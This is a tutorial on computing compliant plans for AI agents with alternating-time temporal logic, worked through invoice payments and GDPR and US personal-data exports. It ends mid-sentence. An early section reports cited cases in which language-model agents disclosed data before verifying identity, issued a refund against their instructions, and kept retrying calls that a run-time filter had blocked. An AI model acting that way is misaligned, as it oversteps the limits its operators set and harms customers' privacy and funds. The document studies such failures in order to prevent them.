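# Computing compliant plans for AI agents with alternating-time temporal logic: payments and personal-data exports

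## What it means to compute a plan from a compliance rule

An AI agent is a language model that can call software tools and chooses which call to make next. Companies now use such agents in *workflows*, multi-step business tasks shared by software and people, such as paying an invoice. A *compliance rule* limits which steps may happen, in what order and with whose consent. Computing a plan from a compliance rule means giving a solver a description of the workflow and a formula that expresses the rule, and getting back instructions that keep the agent within the rule whatever the other people and systems do. The formula is written in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a formal language for stating what a group of participants can bring about even if everyone else acts against them.

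Suppose an invoice agent calls a payment tool on Monday to pay a supplier 8,000 euros, but the finance manager has not yet approved the invoice. The manager approves it on Tuesday, and the agent makes an identical call. The company's rules forbid the first call and permit the second, but a filter that checks each call in isolation cannot distinguish them. The same problem arises for an export agent that may send customer records to a recipient outside the company only after the customer has consented.

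Language models do make such mistakes. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested a retail service agent whose policy required it to confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. When a customer asked to return a camera, the agent fetched and disclosed her order details first, although a second language model was supervising its steps. In another of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to refund a credit card purchase to a PayPal account, although its instructions prohibited this. That call was wrong because of how the customer had paid, which was in the purchase record before the conversation began. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, use the example of a travel manual that forbids a flight booking at step 2 but allows one at step 5, because by then the agent has checked the distance.

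### Checking, blocking and computing

A company that has written its rule formally can use it in three different ways. The first is to check an existing plan. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts the workflow graph from the code of an agent framework and tests, before release, whether every path to a sensitive tool passes through a human. The test deletes the human nodes from the graph and searches from the start node. If the search still reaches the payment tool, some path bypasses the approver. Of 18 workflows tested, 55% violated a policy that required a human gate, but the researchers had built these workflows themselves, so the figure doesn't measure how common the fault is in companies. When a plan fails the check, the developer has to fix it and run the check again.

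Blocking happens later, while the agent is working. A program between the agent and its tools checks each call the agent proposes and stops any that would break a rule. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) found that this run-time enforcement is the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. An agent whose call is blocked also still needs a permitted way to finish its task. Anand and colleagues saw agents repeatedly retry the blocked call.

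The third job is *synthesis*, in which a solver computes the plan from a model of the workflow and a formula. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026) compares language models with ltlsynt, a conventional solver for temporal-logic formulas. It notes that ltlsynt's results in principle need no checking, because the solver guarantees correctness by construction. The language models' answers had to go through a model checker, a program that decides whether a formula holds in a model. The solver's guarantee applies only to the model and formula it is given, so if the workflow model leaves out something the bank can do, the plan offers no protection against it.

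The same method can determine which calls to block and which to recommend. Anand and colleagues turn their rules into a game between the agent and its environment, and compute both from that game.

### The game model

A flowchart records which step can follow which, but usually not who decides. This matters for a compliance rule, which may let an approver refuse an invoice without letting the agent refuse to submit it. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman designed alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) for open systems, whose behavior depends on their surroundings as well as their own state. They presented it in 1997 and published the full account, *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, in 2002. A payment workflow is an open system because the approver, the supplier and the bank all make choices that the agent does not control.

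ATL formulas are true or false in a *game model*, which the literature calls a concurrent game structure. It is a finite description of the states a workflow can be in, the players, the actions open to each player, and the state that follows from each combination of actions. A *player* is anyone or anything whose choices change the state. Written as a tuple, the model is

M = ⟨k, Q, Π, π, d, δ⟩

where

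- k is the number of players;
- Q is a finite set of states;
- Π is a finite set of propositions, such as "approved" or "paid";
- π gives, for each state q, the propositions that are true in q;
- d gives, for each player a and state q, the number dₐ(q) of actions open to a in q, which is always at least one;
- δ gives, for each state and each choice of one action per player, the single state that comes next.

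A very small payment workflow fits this definition with two players and six states.

| State | True there | Agent may | Approver may | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| received | nothing | wait, request, pay | wait | request leads to *requested*, pay to *breach* |
| requested | requested | wait, pay | wait, approve, reject | pay leads to *breach*; otherwise the approver's choice decides |
| approved | approved | wait, pay | wait | pay leads to *settled* |
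| rejected | rejected | wait, pay | wait | pay leads to *breach* |
| settled | approved, paid | wait | wait | no change |
| breach | paid | wait | wait | no change |

If both players wait, the state stays as it is. In *requested*, the players choose at the same time, so the agent can pay in the same step in which the approver approves. This counts as a breach in the model because the agent did not wait for the answer. The table has to include moves that the rule forbids, because the model describes what the agent is able to do. The solver then picks out the moves the agent should make.

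### The ATL operators

In an ATL formula, double angle brackets enclose a *coalition*, the set of players whose actions the plan may choose. A statement about time follows the brackets. The sign ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

| Operator | Example | Plain reading | In *received* |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, next | ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ X requested | The agent can make sure that its request is with the approver one step from now. | true |
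| G, always | ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ G ¬(paid ∧ ¬approved) | The agent can make sure that no payment ever goes out without approval. | true |
| F, eventually | ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ F (paid ∧ approved) | The agent can make sure that an approved payment goes out at some point. | false |
| U, until | ⟨⟨agent, approver⟩⟩ (¬paid U approved) | Together the two can make sure that approval comes and that the invoice stays unpaid until then. | true |

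The full grammar has two rules. Every proposition is a formula. If φ and ψ are formulas and A is any coalition, then ¬φ, φ ∨ ψ ("φ or ψ"), ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U ψ) are formulas too. "Eventually φ" abbreviates "true until φ".

The brackets have an exact meaning, which rests on the idea of a strategy. A *strategy* for a player is a function that takes any finite history of states and returns one of the actions open to that player in the last of them. So it is a rule for every situation, and a fixed list of steps would not do. Give each member of A a strategy and start in state q. The members follow their strategies, all other players do whatever the model allows, and the result is a set of possible runs, written out(q, f), where f stands for the chosen strategies. Then, with λ[i] for the state at position i of a run λ:

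- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ holds in q if there is an f such that, for every λ in out(q, f), φ holds in λ[1].
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ holds in q if there is an f such that, for every λ in out(q, f), φ holds in λ[i] for all i ≥ 0.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U ψ) holds in q if there is an f such that every λ in out(q, f) has a position i ≥ 0 where ψ holds, with φ true at every position before i.

The order of the quantifiers matters because "there is a strategy" comes before "every run", so a single strategy must work in every run that can result from it. Suppose the agent's strategy is to request approval, wait, and pay only once the payment is approved. The approver may then approve, reject, or stay silent forever. None of the resulting runs contains an unapproved payment, so the strategy establishes the "always" formula in the table. It does not establish the "eventually" formula, because no approved payment occurs if the approver rejects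 or stays silent. No other strategy lets the agent guarantee an approved payment either, so the "eventually" formula is false.

This is a strict, worst-case standard. Alur and colleagues explain it as a game in which a protagonist first picks the coalition's moves and an antagonist then picks all the others, so the rest of the world may respond as if it had seen the coalition's choice. Suppose a customer can withdraw consent in the same step in which the export agent sends her file. The agent can then guarantee that no file ever arrives without current consent only by never sending one. If that seems absurd, the company should check the model before concluding that the rule is wrong. Perhaps consent ought to be locked while a transfer is under way.

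A formula can be false even if nobody else can force the opposite outcome. Suppose two payment processors must each pick one of two settlement channels at the same moment, and the transfer succeeds only if they pick the same one. Neither processor can force the transfer to succeed or to fail. Alur and colleagues prove this in general with a two-player game of the same form. They add that in models where only one player has a choice in each state, either the coalition can secure its goal or the remaining players can prevent it.

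Runs in the original definition are infinite, but the processing of an invoice eventually ends. The small model handles this by letting *settled* and *breach* repeat forever. *ATL*AS* (2025) instead uses a variant of the logic that has the same syntax but whose formulas refer to finite runs.

One restriction in the grammar is easy to trip over. Every temporal operator in ATL needs its own coalition bracket directly in front of it. A company might want its agent to avoid unapproved payments and also to get the invoice paid, and might write

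⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ G ¬(paid ∧ ¬approved) ∧ ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ F paid

This formula is true in *received* but useless, because the agent can satisfy the left half by waiting forever and the right half by paying at once without approval. It doesn't require a single strategy to do both. The richer logic ATL* can express that requirement as ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩(G ¬(paid ∧ ¬approved) ∧ F paid), which is correctly false in *received* because the approver can always withhold approval. ATL*'s added freedom makes formulas much harder to check, but *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes it as still the dominant specification language for tools that verify multi-agent systems.

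### The same question in three logics

Two older logics also deal with the order of events, and both are widely used to check software. The difference shows up when we use each one to check whether the payment workflow stays free of unapproved payments.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a single run. Its version of the rule is G ¬(paid ∧ ¬approved), with no bracket. The run *received, requested, approved, settled* satisfies this formula, but the run *received, breach* does not. A system satisfies an LTL formula only if all its runs do, so the workflow as a whole does not satisfy this one. That result is correct but of little use for finding a plan, since it shows only that the agent can break the rule.

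Computation tree logic (CTL) can express that a property holds on some run or on all runs. The claim "on all runs, no unapproved payment" is false, for the reason just given, while "on some run, no unapproved payment" is true. But all the players' choices together determine the run, so the second claim means only that unapproved payments can be avoided if all the players happen to cooperate.

An ATL formula states who can guarantee that a rule is kept, in this case that no payment is made without approval. ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ G ¬(paid ∧ ¬approved) is true, but ⟨⟨approver⟩⟩ G ¬(paid ∧ ¬approved) is false, because nothing the approver does in this model can stop the agent from paying immediately. A compliance officer can conclude that compliance currently depends entirely on the agent, and that giving the approver a real veto requires changing the payment tool so that it needs the approver's release.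 *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) explains that older logics express how a system will evolve, while ATL* also expresses who can direct it.

CTL's two questions are the extreme cases of ATL. "Some run" is the bracket with every player in it, and "all runs" is the empty bracket. ATL adds the brackets that contain some of the players but not all. Alur and colleagues illustrate the difference with processors that share a memory. In CTL, the requirement that a processor never gets permanently stuck means only that all the processors together could let it read and write, while in ATL it means that the processor can do so no matter what the others do.

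### From a true formula to a plan

The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true only if a suitable strategy exists, so a program that establishes its truth is close to having found one. Alur and colleagues state that synthesizing a controller that keeps a machine in its safe states amounts to model-checking the formula ⟨⟨control⟩⟩ G safe. Many model checkers can return the strategy along with the result. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (Léveillé, 2025) presents ATLantis, a tool that converts such strategies into plans that software can execute.

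A strategy may depend on the entire history, but Alur and colleagues note that strategies without memory are enough for ATL, as opposed to ATL*. The plan can therefore be a table with one action for each state. Such a table can follow compliance rules about earlier events because the states themselves record the relevant history. For example, *received* and *approved* are different states, so the table can list "request" for the first and "pay" for the second.

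The computed plan depends on who is named in the brackets. The formula ⟨⟨agent, approver⟩⟩(¬paid U (paid ∧ approved)) is true in *received*, and a strategy for it has the agent request approval, wait and then pay, while the approver approves. The company can install only the agent's half of this strategy. Because the joint strategy never leads to *rejected*, the solver can put any action in the table's row for that state, including "pay". If a real approver rejects an invoice, an agent following its half of the plan could therefore pay it anyway, even though the solver made no error. For a prohibition to hold whatever everyone else does, the brackets must contain only the agent.

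All of this assumes that every player can see the current state and remember the past ones, as Lomuscio and Raimondi (2006) point out in *Model Checking Knowledge, Strategies, and Games in Multi-Agent Systems*. In their example of what goes wrong otherwise, an agent has two actions and cannot tell which of two states it is in. One action succeeds only in the first state, and the other only in the second. The formula for "the agent can succeed" is true in both states when each state is checked separately, but the agent could succeed only by guessing. An invoice agent that cannot see whether the bank has placed a hold on an account may face this kind of choice.

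## Describing the workflow as a game between the agent, people and systems

Before running a solver, the modeller must turn the workflow into a game model, the finite description of states, players and actions that ATL formulas refer to. The modeller lists the players, then the relevant facts, then each player's possible actions, and finally what each action changes. The example is again an invoice, but the agent must now check the supplier's bank details as well as get approval, because a genuine-looking invoice can carry a fraudster's account number.

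### Players, facts and actions

Three players can change the state of the invoice: the AI agent, Bot; a bank registry, an outside service that reports whether an account belongs to the named supplier; and an approver in the finance department. The supplier is not a player, because nothing it does after sending the invoice affects the case. If suppliers could withdraw invoices, they would be players too. In the export workflow, the customer is a player because she can give or refuse consent.

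Three facts describe the invoice at any moment:

- bank details: unchecked, pending, verified or mismatched;
- approval: none, requested, granted or refused;
- status: open, paid or held.

"Held" means Bot has set the invoice aside for a person to deal with. A state has one value for each fact, and every case starts in the state (unchecked, none, open).

| Player | Action | When the player has it | What it changes |
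|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | check | on its turn, if bank details are unchecked | bank details become pending |
| Bot | request | on its turn, if approval is none | approval becomes requested |
| Bot | pay | on any of its turns | status becomes paid |
| Bot | hold | on any of its turns | status becomes held |
| Bot | wait | always | nothing |
| Registry | match, mismatch | when bank details are pending | bank details become verified or mismatched |
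| Approver | grant, refuse | when approval is requested | approval becomes granted or refused |

As in the six-state model, the table lists what the agent is able to do, including actions the company's payment policy forbids. Bot can "pay" on any of its turns, even if the approver has refused and the bank details don't match, because the raw payment tool takes an account number and an amount and sends the money without checking the approval.

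In each step only one player has a choice, and the current state determines which player that is. Alur and colleagues call this kind of model turn-based synchronous. The registry moves while bank details are pending, the approver moves while a request is open, and Bot moves otherwise. The other players can only wait. In a closed case every player can only wait, so closed cases never change.

Because turns alternate in the model, Bot can have only one question pending at a time, although real software could ask the registry and the approver simultaneously. Asking them one after the other takes longer but makes no payment less safe. The model also rules out paying while Bot is waiting for an answer, but the payment tool would still accept the call. The software that runs Bot must therefore suspend it until the answer arrives.

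The approver in this model has to answer, unlike the approver in the six-state model, who could stay silent forever. This is realistic only if the company's approval system records a refusal when a deadline passes. Without a deadline, the approver also needs a "wait" action, and Bot can no longer guarantee that a case will close once it asks for approval.

### Counting the states

The three facts have 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 combinations of values, but the workflow can reach only 33 of them. The next table shows whose turn it is in each open case.

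| Bank details | No approval | Requested | Granted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | Bot | Approver | Bot | Bot |
| Pending | Registry | impossible | Registry | Registry |
| Verified | Bot | Approver | Bot | Bot |
| Mismatched | Bot | Approver | Bot | Bot |

The limit of one pending question rules out one of the 16 cells, which leaves 15 open states. Only Bot can close a case, and it moves in nine of these states. In each of the nine it can close the case by paying or holding, so there are 9 × 2 = 18 closed states. This gives 15 + 18 = 33 states in total.

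Nine of the 18 closed states are payments, and only one of them has both verified bank details and a granted approval. The model includes the other eight so that a plan can avoid them.

### Uncertain outcomes as another player's choice

When Bot checks an account, it can't predict the registry's answer. A flowchart would show this as an arrow that splits in two, but a game model's transition function gives exactly one next state for each combination of actions. The modeller therefore uses two steps. Bot's check leads to "pending", and the registry's answer then determines the next state.

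Whether the formula is true depends on which player makes the choice. Alur and colleagues distinguish internal nondeterminism, the choices a system makes itself, from external nondeterminism, the choices its environment makes. If the modeller gave Bot two actions, "check and find a match" and "check and find a mismatch", the formula ⟨⟨Bot⟩⟩ F verified would be true at the start, and the solver would return a plan in which Bot chooses to find a match. With the registry as a player, the formula is false because the registry may return "mismatch".

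The model lets the registry choose its answer freely, so Bot needs a plan that works whether or not the account belongs to the supplier. The registry isn't actually Bot's opponent, and the correct answer was settled before Bot asked. The model also doesn't account for how likely each answer is. Even if 999 accounts in 1,000 match, a mismatch counts as much as a match. That suits a prohibition, which should hold in rare cases too, but it is a harsh standard for a question like "will this invoice get paid?"

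The same technique works for unreliable equipment. *MCMAS v1.2.2*, the user manual of the model checker MCMAS, gives an example in which a sender transmits a bit to a receiver over a channel that can drop messages. At each step the Environment, a special agent for shared infrastructure, chooses whether to let messages through from the sender, the receiver, both or neither. The sender is guaranteed to eventually know that the bit has arrived only if the modeller adds a fairness condition, which requires the channel to work in both directions infinitely often, because the Environment could otherwise block every message forever.

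The payment model needs no fairness condition because the registry has no "wait" action on its turn, so it always answers a check. If the real registry sometimes times out, the modeller should add "unavailable" as an answer that returns the bank details to unchecked. Bot may then get that answer every time it asks, so no plan can guarantee that the check will finish.

### Dropping and merging facts

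The model leaves out almost everything printed on the invoice, including the amount, the due date and the supplier's name. A fact has to stay in if a compliance rule refers to it, or if it affects which actions a player has or what those actions lead to. The amount can be left out as long as the company treats all invoices alike. If the company wants stricter treatment for invoices above 10,000 euros, the model has to include the amount, but only as a fact with two values, "up to 10,000" and "above 10,000". Even this doubles the model to 66 states. Each added fact multiplies the number of states in this way, which is the main reason to leave facts out.

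*Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga and Kim, 2022) turns this kind of simplification into a method. A modeller can remove a variable, merge several variables into one, or group a variable's values, in all or part of the model. To remove a variable, the method finds every step that depended on it and replaces each with one copy for every value the variable could have had there.

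The simplified model may then allow steps that the full model does not. Jamroga and Kim call it a may-abstraction if it also keeps every step of the full model. A property that holds on all runs of a may-abstraction also holds on all runs of the full model. A property that fails on some run may still hold in the full model, since one of the extra steps may have caused the failure. They also construct must-abstractions, which contain only steps that the full model has, so a property that fails on some run of a must-abstraction also fails in the full model.

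Their proof covers statements about all runs, but not ATL statements about what a coalition can bring about. In ATL, some player must control the extra steps that appear when the modeller drops a fact. Suppose the bank rejects payments when the company's account is short of money, and the modeller drops the account balance. The action "pay" now sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. If the modeller gives Bot the choice between the two results, the solver will treat Bot as able to make the payment succeed. If the choice goes to a new player, the bank, any plan for Bot must handle both results. It is therefore safer for players outside the coalition to control any choice that a dropped fact leaves open. In the 33-state model, every payment is assumed to go through, so the issue does not arise.

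Merging values can also damage a model in less obvious ways. The rule "never pay into an unverified account" depends only on whether the details are verified, so merging "unchecked" and "mismatched" into "not verified" preserves the rule's meaning and reduces the model from 33 states to 23. But the company can no longer require Bot to hold an invoice after a mismatch, because the merged model doesn't distinguish a mismatch from a check that Bot never made. And since Bot must be able to check details that are "not verified", it can now check a bad account repeatedly until the registry returns "match".

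Jamroga and Kim warn that grouping states may remove essential information, and that in realistic cases modellers may not be verifying what they think they are. *Practical Model Reductions for Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) presents a tool for the same method. The user selects the variables, because choosing them requires a good understanding of the domain. For invoices, the accounts department is more likely to have that understanding than the engineers are.

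### The model in MCMAS's input language

MCMAS reads models written in ISPL (Interpreted Systems Programming Language). An ISPL file describes each agent by its variables, its actions, a *protocol* that lists the actions available to it in each situation, and an *evolution* section that gives the new values of its variables. Lomuscio and Raimondi, who added ATL to MCMAS, explain how this corresponds to a game model, with the protocols determining which actions each player has and the evolution sections together forming the transition function.

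This fragment contains the shared facts and Bot:

```
Agent Environment
  Obsvars:
    bank     : {unchecked, pending, verified, mismatched};
    approval : {none, requested, granted, refused};
    status   : {open, paid, held};
  end Obsvars
  Actions = {tick};
  Protocol:
    Other : {tick};
  end Protocol
  Evolution:
    bank=pending       if Bot.Action=check;
    bank=verified      if Registry.Action=match;
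    bank=mismatched    if Registry.Action=mismatch;
    approval=requested if Bot.Action=request;
    approval=granted   if Approver.Action=grant;
    approval=refused   if Approver.Action=refuse;
    status=paid        if Bot.Action=pay;
    status=held        if Bot.Action=hold;
  end Evolution
end Agent

Agent Bot
  Vars:
    idle : boolean;      -- never changes
  end Vars
  Actions = {check, request, pay, hold, wait};
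  Protocol:
    Environment.status=open and Environment.bank=unchecked
      and !(Environment.approval=requested) : {check};
    Environment.status=open and Environment.approval=none
      and !(Environment.bank=pending) : {request};
    Environment.status=open and !(Environment.bank=pending)
      and !(Environment.approval=requested) : {pay, hold, wait};
    Other : {wait};
  end Protocol
  Evolution:
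    idle=true if idle=true;
  end Evolution
end Agent
```

The Environment holds the three facts, and its only action, "tick", has no effect. Every agent can see variables under `Obsvars`. Only agents that list a variable by name can see it if it is under `Vars` in the Environment, so a modeller can hide a fact from Bot by putting it there and leaving it off Bot's list. When several protocol lines apply at once, Bot can take any of their actions. The variable `idle` is included only because the grammar requires every ordinary agent to have at least one variable and one evolution line.

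Registry and Approver follow the same pattern with their own actions. The rest of the file defines the propositions, the starting state, the coalitions and the formulas. Léveillé's example file for ATLantis has a similar layout. Its Environment contains the positions of two treasure hunters, and each hunter is an agent.

An evolution line gives the new value before `if` and the condition after it. If no line applies, nothing changes. This keeps the file short, but a missing line can go unnoticed. If the modeller forgets the line for "hold", the file still fits the grammar, but Bot's "hold" does nothing and the nine held states become unreachable. MCMAS prints the number of reachable states after each run, so a modeller who has first counted the states by hand can spot the error when it prints 24 instead of 33.

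### Three modelling errors

If Bot is allowed to pay while a request is pending, it can pay in the same step in which the approver grants the request. The next state then has both "granted" and "paid". This state satisfies a formula that forbids paid invoices without approval, although Bot paid before it had an answer. A plan computed for Bot and the approver together might use this move because it saves a step.

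The error may not show up in the state count. If the file sets ISPL's `SingleAssignment` option, both changes take effect together and the count stays at 33. Under the default, `MultiAssignment`, MCMAS applies only one of the two evolution lines at a time. The payment can then go through while the request is still pending, and the count rises to 36. The same pair of actions can also have two results with no player choosing between them, which the definition of a game model does not allow.

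MCMAS's simulator shows the error under either option. When started with `-s`, it lists the combinations of actions available in each state, including one that pairs "pay" by Bot with "grant" by the approver. The six-state model dealt with this by treating a simultaneous payment as a breach, while the 33-state model makes the players take turns.

Suppose Bot also has a tool for editing supplier records, but the modeller left it out because the process document doesn't mention it. Verified bank details then stay verified in the model, but the real Bot could have an account verified, change the number and pay someone else.

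The harm from omitting an action depends on whose action it is. If it is Bot's own, the omission doesn't matter as long as Bot follows its plan exactly, because the plan never uses that action. But a language model that has the editing tool may call it anyway, and a filter derived from the game model would have no entry for that call. Omitting another player's action is worse, because that action can make the plan fail even if Bot follows it exactly. For example, an approver might be able to revoke an approval after granting it.

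The simplest way to find missing tools is to compare the model's actions with the list of tools that the agent's software exposes. Each tool should correspond to an action, unless the modeller can explain why it changes none of the facts. The modeller can also use the model checker to test statements that staff can judge from experience. The faulty model satisfies "once verified, bank details stay verified", but a clerk who updates supplier records every week will know that this is false. A step in real logs that the model cannot reproduce can also reveal the gap. The repair is to add an action, "amend", that resets the bank details to unchecked. This adds no states, but the company must decide whether an amendment should also cancel the approval.

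Two systems may use the same word for different things. A purchasing system may mark an order "approved" when a department head agrees to buy something, while the accounting system marks an invoice "approved" when the finance manager agrees to pay it. If the model represents both as a single fact, and the software sets that fact from the purchasing system, Bot will pay invoices the finance manager has never seen.

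*Agentic AI Governance in the Reasoning Layer* (Doyle-Spare, 2026), an independent practitioner's response to a Basel Committee on Banking Supervision consultation, describes a similar failure. In its hypothetical example, a bank's credit agent combines three systems' definitions of "approved" into one that no credit committee has authorized, yet every system records a compliant outcome. Nothing about this failure is specific to credit.

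Checking formulas or running simulations will not reveal this error, because the model is consistent and only its connection to the company's data is wrong. To find it, the modeller has to record, for every value of every fact, which system and field it comes from and what event sets it. If the entry for "granted" names two fields, the modeller should look for cases where they disagree, such as an approved order with an unapproved invoice. If such cases exist, the model needs two facts, and the compliance rule has to specify which approval it refers to.

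## Writing compliance rules as formulas

A formula can refer only to facts that the game model records. Writing one therefore starts with reading the text of the obligation and deciding, for each condition, whether a system can record it as true or false or somebody has to judge it. The condition "the finance manager granted approval" can go directly into a model once the company has settled which approval it means, but "the transfer is necessary" cannot, because somebody has to judge whether it is true.

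### Facts and judgments in the source texts

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, covers exports of personal data in its Chapter V. The text is in CNPD's *Transfers of personal data to third countries or international organisations*, a page of Luxembourg's data protection authority. Article 44 already has the shape of a formula, since it allows a transfer "only if" the sender meets the chapter's conditions. There are three main ways to meet them:

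- The European Commission has decided that the destination ensures an "adequate" level of protection (Article 45).
- The sender has provided "appropriate safeguards", such as the Commission's standard contract clauses, and the people concerned have enforceable rights and effective legal remedies (Article 46).
- One of a list of exceptions applies (Article 49). For instance, the person has explicitly consented after learning of the risks, or the transfer is "necessary" for a contract or a legal claim.

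"Adequate" is the easiest of these words to model, even though it seems the vaguest. The Commission publishes a list of the countries it has approved, so the agent only has to look a country up. A decision may cover only certain sectors of a country, and the Commission can suspend or repeal it, so the agent has to check the recipient's sector too, and do so shortly before the transfer. There is no such list for "necessary", so the company has to appoint someone, such as its privacy officer, to decide each case. The model then includes the officer as a player and the sign-off as a fact. A plan can guarantee that no file leaves before the officer signs, but not that the officer judged correctly.

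With → for "if … then", the export rule becomes

⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ G (sending → listed ∨ safeguards ∨ consent ∨ signed)

Here "sending" is true only in the step when the data leave the company. "Safeguards" stands for both conditions of Article 46, and "consent" means that the customer consented after learning of the risks. If "warned" and "consented" were separate facts in the model, a customer who consented first and read the warning afterwards would satisfy both.

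The last exception in Article 49 mixes facts and judgments. It allows a transfer that is not repetitive, concerns a limited number of people and serves "compelling legitimate interests" that those people's interests do not override. The company must also inform the supervisory authority and the people concerned. A system can record both notices, but a privacy officer has to judge whether the interests are compelling. The article gives no figure for "limited number", so a lawyer has to choose one before the system can treat that condition as a fact.

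The US rule on bulk sensitive data is a prohibition with exceptions. The Department of Justice issued it in January 2025, and Federal Register's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) describes its parts: classes of prohibited and restricted transactions, the "countries of concern" and "covered persons" they involve, and licenses for transactions the rule would otherwise forbid. eCFR's *Title 28* still listed it as Part 202 in July 2026. Section 202.301, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions*, forbids any US person to "knowingly" engage in data brokerage with such a country or person unless another provision authorizes it. As a formula:

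⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ G (brokering ∧ (concern ∨ covered) → authorized)

The formula leaves out "knowingly" because the model has no record of what the company knew. This makes the formula stricter than the law, which is the safe way to err for a prohibition. The agent still needs a way to find out whether a recipient is a covered person, so the company has to screen recipients and record the result.

Some parts of this rule translate almost word for word. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *An Unprecedented Cross-Border Data Regulatory Regime* (2025), explains that US companies providing such data to non-US partners must have a contract clause that bars the partner from passing it on to a country of concern or covered person. This is simple to express because the clause is either in the contract or not. Deciding what counts as a transfer can be harder. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Issues Final Rule* points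 out that giving a covered person AI-generated information based on bulk identifiers could be a prohibited transaction if the recipient knows the algorithm and can use it to recover the identifiers. So "brokering" may have to be true when the agent answers a question in a chat, as well as when it calls the export tool.

Dual approval, the requirement that two people release a payment, usually comes from a company's own payment policy. A rule like "two managers must approve invoices above 10,000 euros" contains an amount, a number of people and an order, all of which a model can represent. American companies have a strong reason to get dual approval right. A law firm's article on Mondaq, a legal news site, explains that a bank and its business customer may agree in advance on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows that procedure in good faith, the payment order generally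 binds the customer even if it was unauthorized.

Card networks add rules about what a user has delegated to an agent. Visa released its framework for agent payments on April 18, 2026, according to the Mondaq article *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). According to the article, platforms that let users order through agents must register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match the scope of the delegation, and keep records. Visa leaves some security details out of the public edition of its rules, so that edition is not a complete list of clauses. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* describes a record that links the cardholder's identity, the specific instructions and the agent's action. This record supplies the facts a formula needs, such as the amount the user allowed.

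Writing rules as formulas cannot supply conditions the user never stated. The Mondaq article describes an agent that follows every instruction when booking a connecting flight but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. A solver that checked only those instructions would also accept the booking.

| Source | A formula can state | Someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 45 | the country and sector are on the Commission's list | whether protection there is adequate |
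| GDPR, Article 46 | the parties signed standard clauses before the transfer | whether legal remedies are effective |
| GDPR, Article 49 | the customer learned the risks, then consented, then the data left | whether a transfer is necessary, or an interest compelling |
| US bulk data rule | no brokerage with a country of concern or covered person without authorization | whether the company acted knowingly |
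| Dual approval | two managers approved before the payment | whether they examined the invoice |
| Card-network delegation | amount, merchant type and date match the instruction | whether the user would want this purchase |

### Four patterns

The usual approval rules and most of the clauses in the middle column fit one of four patterns. The examples use Bot and the 33-state payment model, except the export rule in the second row.

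| Rule in English | Formula |
|---|---|
| Never B without A | ⟨⟨Bot⟩⟩ G (paid → granted) |
| A before B | ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ G (sending → warned) |
| Every request is answered | ⟨⟨⟩⟩ G (requested → ⟨⟨⟩⟩ F (granted ∨ refused)) |
| No one completes a payment alone | ¬⟨⟨Bot⟩⟩ F paid ∧ ¬⟨⟨Approver⟩⟩ F paid |

The formulas for "never B without A" and "A before B" have the same form but need different kinds of facts for A. For "warning before payment", A can be "warned", which stays true once the customer has read the warning. For "never send without consent", A must become false when the customer withdraws consent, whereas "consent before sending" would still allow a transfer after the withdrawal. B should be true only while the data is being sent. If the export model used the lasting status "sent" instead of "sending", the formula would become false when a customer withdrew her consent a week after the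 transfer, even though the transfer was lawful.

Writing the order with "until", as in ⟨⟨Bot⟩⟩(¬paid U granted), also requires approval to arrive eventually, so the formula is false in the payment model, where the approver may refuse. People who write "no payment until approval" rarely mean to promise an approval. The version with G doesn't require one, and in the payment model it also captures the order, because nobody can revoke an approval there.

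The formula in the third row has empty brackets, so it requires every request to be answered whatever anyone does. It is true in the payment model because the approver must answer. If both brackets contained the approver, the formula would only mean that the approver always *can* answer, and it would be true even if the approver never did. This is because the two brackets can use different strategies, so the inner strategy can lead to an answer even if the outer one never does.

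The patterns also differ in whether a finite log of events can prove that a run breaks or satisfies them. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) distinguishes safety formulas from co-safe ones. If a run breaks a safety formula, some finite part of the run proves it. For example, a log containing an unapproved payment proves a breach of a rule against such payments. Co-safe formulas have finite proofs of satisfaction instead, so a log containing an approved payment proves that "an approved payment goes out" is satisfied. A finite log of an endless run can't prove that "every request is answered" is broken, because a late answer may still come, or that it is satisfied, because another request may come.

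### Why two guarantees do not make one plan

A company wants Bot to avoid mistakes and also to finish its work. Let

ok = (paid → verified ∧ granted) ∧ (held → mismatched ∨ refused)

closed = paid ∨ held

Bot may pay an invoice only if the bank details have been verified and approval has been granted, and may set an invoice aside only if one of the two answers was negative.

As in the six-state model, two formulas with separate brackets can both be true even when no single plan achieves both goals. ⟨⟨Bot⟩⟩F paid is true at the start of a case because Bot can pay at once, and ⟨⟨Bot⟩⟩G ok is true because Bot can wait forever. But if the approver refuses every request, any payment makes "ok" false, so no single strategy achieves both.

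Two prohibitions are easy to combine, because "always φ" and "always ψ" together mean "always both", and ⟨⟨Bot⟩⟩G(φ ∧ ψ) is an ordinary ATL formula. That is why "ok" can collect all the prohibitions. To add the goal of finishing, the company can use "until":

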